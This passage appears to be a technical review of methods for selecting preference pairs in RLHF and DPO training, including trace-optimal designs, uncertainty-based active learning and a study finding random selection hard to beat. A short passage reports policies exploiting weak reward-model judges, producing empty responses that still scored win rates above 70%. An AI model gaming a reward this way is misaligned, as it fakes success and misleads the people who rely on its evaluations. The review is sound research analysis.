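For the same precision, uniform sampling needs about 52% more labels than the best design, and the proportional rule needs about 78% more. The proportional rule uses so many labels on the two common answers that too few are left to learn about the rare ones. Uniform sampling uses too many labels on rare answers, including a sixth of the total on comparing two answers that the policy hardly ever gives.

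These figures depend on the best policy resembling the reference model. Suppose one of the rare answers has a true reward 0.5 higher than the others. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy gives that answer 75% of the time. Weighted by the optimal policy, the trace is 0.94 for the plug-in design and 0.61 for uniform sampling, so the plug-in design needs about 54% more labels. The label savings from a design computed from the reference model rely on rare answers staying rare, which is a poor assumption if training is supposed to find better answers.

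### From the formula to a language model

A language model has billions of parameters, so Han and colleagues replace the gradients with features that are cheap to compute. The procedure has five steps:

1. The reference model reads each prompt and response, and its internal activations at the last token become the features $\phi$. In the larger experiment, a standard compression reduces them to 128 numbers.
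2. For each candidate pair, $g_e$ is $\beta$ times the difference between the features of its two responses.
3. A linear regression predicts the reference model's log-probabilities from the features, and its predictions give each response in the pool a weight. The weighted covariance of the features estimates $I(\theta_0)$.
4. An optimiser finds the pair weights $q$ that minimise $\mathrm{tr}(A^{-1} I(\theta_0))$, where $A = \lambda\,\mathrm{Id} + \sum_e q_e\, g_e g_e^\top$, $\mathrm{Id}$ is the identity matrix, and the small number $\lambda$ keeps $A$ invertible.
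5. The developers sample pairs according to $q$, without choosing any pair twice.

The Frank-Wolfe method optimises the design by repeatedly moving some weight to the pair that would lower the trace fastest, which is the one with the largest $g_e^\top A^{-1} I(\theta_0) A^{-1} g_e$. The search covers only pairs in the pool, so it is feasible, unlike the search over all possible texts that a G-optimal design requires. However, the design can't include a good response that the reference model didn't write.

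Step 3 is also questionable when the reference model generated the responses in the pool, because its common responses already appear more often there and the weights then favour them again.

### Experiments with the trace criterion

Han and colleagues first test the design on two simulated problems that satisfy their assumptions. In one, a policy chooses from a list of responses, each with its own parameter. In the other, the reward is linear in features that combine prompt and response. Both reference policies strongly favour some responses. They compare the plug-in design with an oracle design that knows $\theta^*$, uniform sampling, and the proportional rule. In both simulations, the plug-in design stays close to the oracle and has a smaller shortfall in $J$ than uniform sampling and the proportional rule. The proportional rule does poorly and barely improves with more labels in the first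 simulation.

In the first simulation, Han and colleagues chose true rewards that were nearly equal. This keeps the optimal policy closer to the reference model, which favours the plug-in design. A simulation in which a rare response is far better than the others would be a harder test of that design.

The next experiment trains GPT-2-large, a model with 774 million parameters, to continue film reviews from the IMDb dataset, with a sentiment classifier supplying the reward. It contains two tests, each with only 175 comparisons for training:

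- In prompt selection, the model writes two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the design picks 175 of the resulting pairs. The baseline takes the first 175.
- In response selection, there are 175 prompts with eight responses each, and the design picks one of the 28 pairs for each prompt. The baseline takes the first two responses.

Han and colleagues repeat the whole procedure 30 times for prompt selection and 80 times for response selection, with seven values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 5. They report a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence in both tests. The many repetitions make this their most convincing evidence on a language model, although the model is old and the task is easy.

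The largest experiment uses Pythia-2.8B and the 160,800 labelled pairs in the HH-RLHF training split. The design chooses 80,400 or 96,480 of them, and the baseline takes the same number from the start of the dataset. GPT-4.1 then compares each trained model's responses to 500 test prompts with the dataset's preferred responses. The model trained on the design's pairs has the higher win rate at both budgets and all three sampling temperatures.

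This result is harder to interpret. Each prompt has only one pair, so the design selects prompts, not pairs from a larger set of responses. If the dataset is ordered by type of conversation, the first half is a skewed sample, and a random half would be a fairer baseline. A win rate near 50% on 500 prompts has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so small differences could be noise. Before the comparison, Han and colleagues also fine-tuned the reference model on the preferred response of every pair in the pool, so the labels had already influenced the model used to compute the design.

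The budgets are also too large to test the optimal design itself. With 128 features, a design with at most about 8,300 different pairs can always minimise the trace. The theory assumes that labellers can judge each of those pairs repeatedly, but the dataset has only one label per pair. Most of a sample of 80,400 pairs must therefore be pairs that the optimal design does not need.

### Selection that responds to the labels

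Unlike a fixed design, adaptive methods label a small batch of pairs, update the model, and use the updated model to choose the next batch. This is called active learning, and the rule for ranking candidate pairs is called an acquisition function.

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, choose the prompt and the pair of responses about which the reward estimate is most uncertain:

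$$\max_{x,\,y_1,\,y_2}\; \big\|\phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2)\big\|_{H_t^{-1}}, \qquad H_t = \lambda\,\mathrm{Id} + \sum_{s<t} \sigma'(\Delta \hat r_s)\, z_s z_s^\top.$$

Here $z_s$ is the feature difference of an earlier pair and $\Delta\hat r_s$ is its estimated reward gap. GSHF uses a similar measure to choose an exploration policy, while this rule ranks individual pairs. Unlike the trace criterion, the rule does not account for how often the policy will generate the responses.

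Das and colleagues prove that choosing prompts at random can fail. In their example, $N - 1$ prompts provide information about the same direction in a two-dimensional feature space, and the remaining prompt depends on a second direction. If the number of labels $T$ is much smaller than $N$, random selection probably misses that prompt, and the fitted rewards rank its two responses in the wrong order. The uncertainty rule would choose that prompt first or second.

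The theorem measures the loss on the worst prompt, so the failure is less serious than it sounds. With $N = 1{,}000$, that loss is about 6.9 units of reward, but the average over all prompts is 0.007. Das and colleagues prove that the worst-prompt loss of their own method falls roughly as $d\sqrt{\kappa/T}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $\kappa$ is the largest value of $1/\sigma'$. If reward gaps can reach 5, $\kappa$ is about 150.

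In experiments by Das and colleagues on film reviews, their method needed far fewer labels than random selection. A reward model trained on 5% of a pool of 5,000 pairs ranked test pairs more accurately than one trained on a random 40%. A policy trained with 10% of the pairs won 60% of comparisons against one that used a random 40%. On HH-RLHF, with Gemma-2B and 2,000 labels for each method, the win rate was again 60%. But they constructed the pool for that test to show the value of careful selection, making more than half of its 8,000 pairs have a reward gap below 1. The gain might be smaller with an ordinary pool.

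#### Choosing pairs the model is sure about

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, use quantities that DPO already provides. The current model writes two responses to each of a few thousand prompts, and the method labels the 128 pairs with the widest implicit gap,

$$\big|r_\theta(x,y_1) - r_\theta(x,y_2)\big|.$$

A second rule prefers prompts on which the model's responses have high entropy, estimated from $N$ sampled responses as

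$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x).$$

A hybrid rule first selects prompts by entropy and then pairs by implicit gap.

Preferring a wide gap reverses the usual practice in active learning, which is to label the examples the model is least certain about. Muldrew and colleagues want to find pairs that the model ranks wrongly with high confidence, which they argue cause large gradient steps, but the model may rank most wide-gap pairs correctly. At an implicit gap of 3, DPO gives a label a weight of 0.95 if the model ranked the pair wrongly and 0.05 if it ranked the pair correctly. A pair with no gap has a weight of 0.5 either way. Wide-gap pairs therefore have a higher average weight than no-gap pairs only if the model ranks more than half of them wrongly. They may also help because their responses probably differ more from each other.

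The table gives win rates averaged over nine random seeds, against the starting model for reviews and against human-written summaries for Reddit posts. GPT-4 both labelled the pairs and judged the comparisons.

| Task | Labels | Random pairs | Widest implicit gap | Entropy, then gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 256 | 76% | 82% | 81% |
| Film reviews | 512 | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Film reviews | 768 | 88% | 90% | 92% |
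| Reddit summaries | 256 | 55% | 56% | 55% |
| Reddit summaries | 384 | 55% | 58% | 59% |
| Reddit summaries | 512 | 56% | 60% | 59% |

With only 128 labels, the methods performed about equally, as expected, because every implicit gap starts at zero and so gives no basis for ranking pairs. On film reviews, the hybrid rule did slightly better with 512 labels than random selection did with 768, about a third fewer labels. The widest-gap rule's lead on film reviews shrank from 6 points to 2 as labels accumulated. Selecting by entropy alone gave no consistent improvement.

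Both rules require generating many extra responses. On the Reddit task, the widest-gap rule generates 4,096 responses to choose 128 pairs. The hybrid rule first estimates the entropy of 8,192 prompts from eight responses each, which adds about 65,500 responses.

Han and colleagues also cite Kveton and colleagues (2025), who study active learning for DPO. In one setting, they select an informative subset of already labelled pairs, which reduces training time but not the amount of labelling.

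#### Redundant pairs

Ranking pairs individually can fill a batch with near-copies. Suppose a pool contains 50 rewordings of one question, and their pairs all have the same feature difference, of length 1. With $\lambda = 1$ and equal weight for every label, the uncertainty of each pair is 1 before labelling, 0.71 after the first label and 0.14 after the 49th. The practical version of Das and colleagues' method updates these values only between batches, so it could select all 50 pairs at once. The trace design avoids this because it chooses the weights of all pairs jointly.

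*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) identifies redundancy among the selected pairs as one reason earlier attempts at active learning had disappointing results. Its method selects pairs on which the preference model is uncertain, while spreading the prompts widely in feature space. The method needed 33% to 68% fewer labels on two human preference datasets.

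Some methods consider only the responses. *REAL* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2024) averages a model's activations over the tokens of each response, without the prompt, and measures the cosine similarity between the averages. It compares random pairs with the most similar responses, the least similar, and those nearest the centres of two clusters. Dissimilar pairs worked better than similar or random ones, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that choosing such pairs can save up to 65% of labelling work. They attribute the gain to fewer labelling errors, since people find clearly different responses easier to rank.

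### Random selection with modern models

Das et al. and Muldrew et al. experimented on models with at most about 2 billion parameters. *Random Is Hard to Beat* repeats the comparison with the newer models Gemma-2B, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. In each run of online DPO, the current model writes several responses to each prompt, and one of two rules chooses the pairs to label. The active rule is Muldrew et al.'s hybrid of entropy and implicit gap, and the other picks uniformly at random from the same candidates.

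Each run takes 625 training steps with 64 pairs per step and uses every labelled pair four times, so it needs about 10,000 labels. The prompts test harmlessness, helpfulness or general instruction following. The labellers range from a weak reward model (DeBERTa) through two stronger ones (Skywork and Beaver) to three sizes of GPT-5. The labeller also judges how often the trained model beats the model it started from. Seven separate benchmarks check whether the model has lost general ability.

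Across 27 combinations of task, model and judge, random selection has the higher average win rate in 17. Its advantage is clearest with the GPT-5 judges:

| Task | Model | Judge | Random pairs | Active selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5-mini | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B | GPT-5-mini | 68.5% | 65.1% |
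| Instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |

The researchers conclude that active selection offers little or no benefit, but in these six combinations it did worse than random selection every time. On the instruction task, active selection left the model about as good as it was at the start.

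Results with the weaker judges are less informative because a policy can learn to exploit those judges. In one run with Gemma-2B and Beaver, the average response was initially 206 characters long. By step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the win rate was above 70%.

Such collapses account for the best results of active selection. On harmlessness with Gemma-2B and Beaver, random selection lowered average benchmark accuracy by 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9 over three seeds, while active selection left it unchanged. The researchers suggest active selection may reduce variance when training is fragile, but the results on the instruction task don't support this. With DeBERTa as judge, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points under active selection and gained 1.1 under random selection. With Skywork, two of the three models lost more than 9 points under both rules.

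The researchers attribute the strong performance of random selection to the quality of the pool. The current model writes all the candidates, so nearly every pair is relevant to its behavior, and a random sample also covers many kinds of prompt. They add that modern models learn so much in pretraining that preference training mostly adjusts their style, which leaves little for careful selection to improve. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments test neither. A direct test would vary the source of the pool or the strength of the starting model while keeping the selection rule the same.

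### Whether the results conflict

*Random Is Hard to Beat* and the experiments of Han and colleagues differ in almost everything that could matter:

| | Han and colleagues: film reviews | Han and colleagues: HH-RLHF | *Random Is Hard to Beat* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | Reference model's responses | Existing dataset | Current model's responses |
| Selection rule | Trace design | Trace design | Entropy, then implicit gap |
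| Baseline | First pairs in the pool | First pairs in the pool | Random pairs |
| Labels | 175 | 80,400 and 96,480 | About 10,000 |
| Labeller | Sentiment classifier | People | Reward models and GPT-5 |

The results are therefore compatible. The selection rule is a more likely explanation for the difference than the number of labels, because Han and colleagues report gains with both far fewer and far more labels. The trace design spreads labels over the directions that affect the policy, whereas the active rule in *Random Is Hard to Beat* concentrates them on high-entropy prompts and on pairs that the model already ranks with confidence. This rule also favours prompts with long responses, because entropy adds up over tokens. *Random Is Hard to Beat* lists its use of a single active method as a limitation, and it doesn't test methods that reward diversity.

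A useful way of selecting pairs could also have an effect too small for such experiments to detect. If selection reduced the number of labels needed by a third, as in the four-answer example, 10,000 well-chosen pairs would be as useful as 15,000 random ones. At that scale, 50% more labels may raise the win rate by less than the variation between seeds, which was often 1 to 5 points in the GPT-5 runs. A small benefit could therefore explain a tie, but not the clear losses in those runs, which are evidence against the selection rule that the experiment used.

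*Random Is Hard to Beat* also objects that active selection is slow. One cycle of selection, labelling and training took 181 seconds with active selection, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds with random selection. This is a strong argument for random pairs when a cheap automatic judge does the labelling, but it matters much less with human labellers. If a GPU costs $4 an hour, the extra 172 seconds cost about 19 cents per cycle. One minute of a labeller's time at $20 an hour costs 33 cents, and each cycle yields many labels.

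Neither paper compares the trace design with random selection from a pool of responses that the current model has just generated. That comparison would separate the effect of the selection rule from the effect of the pool. It would need a modern model, several random seeds, and label counts from a few hundred upwards, because selection can help most when labels are scarce.
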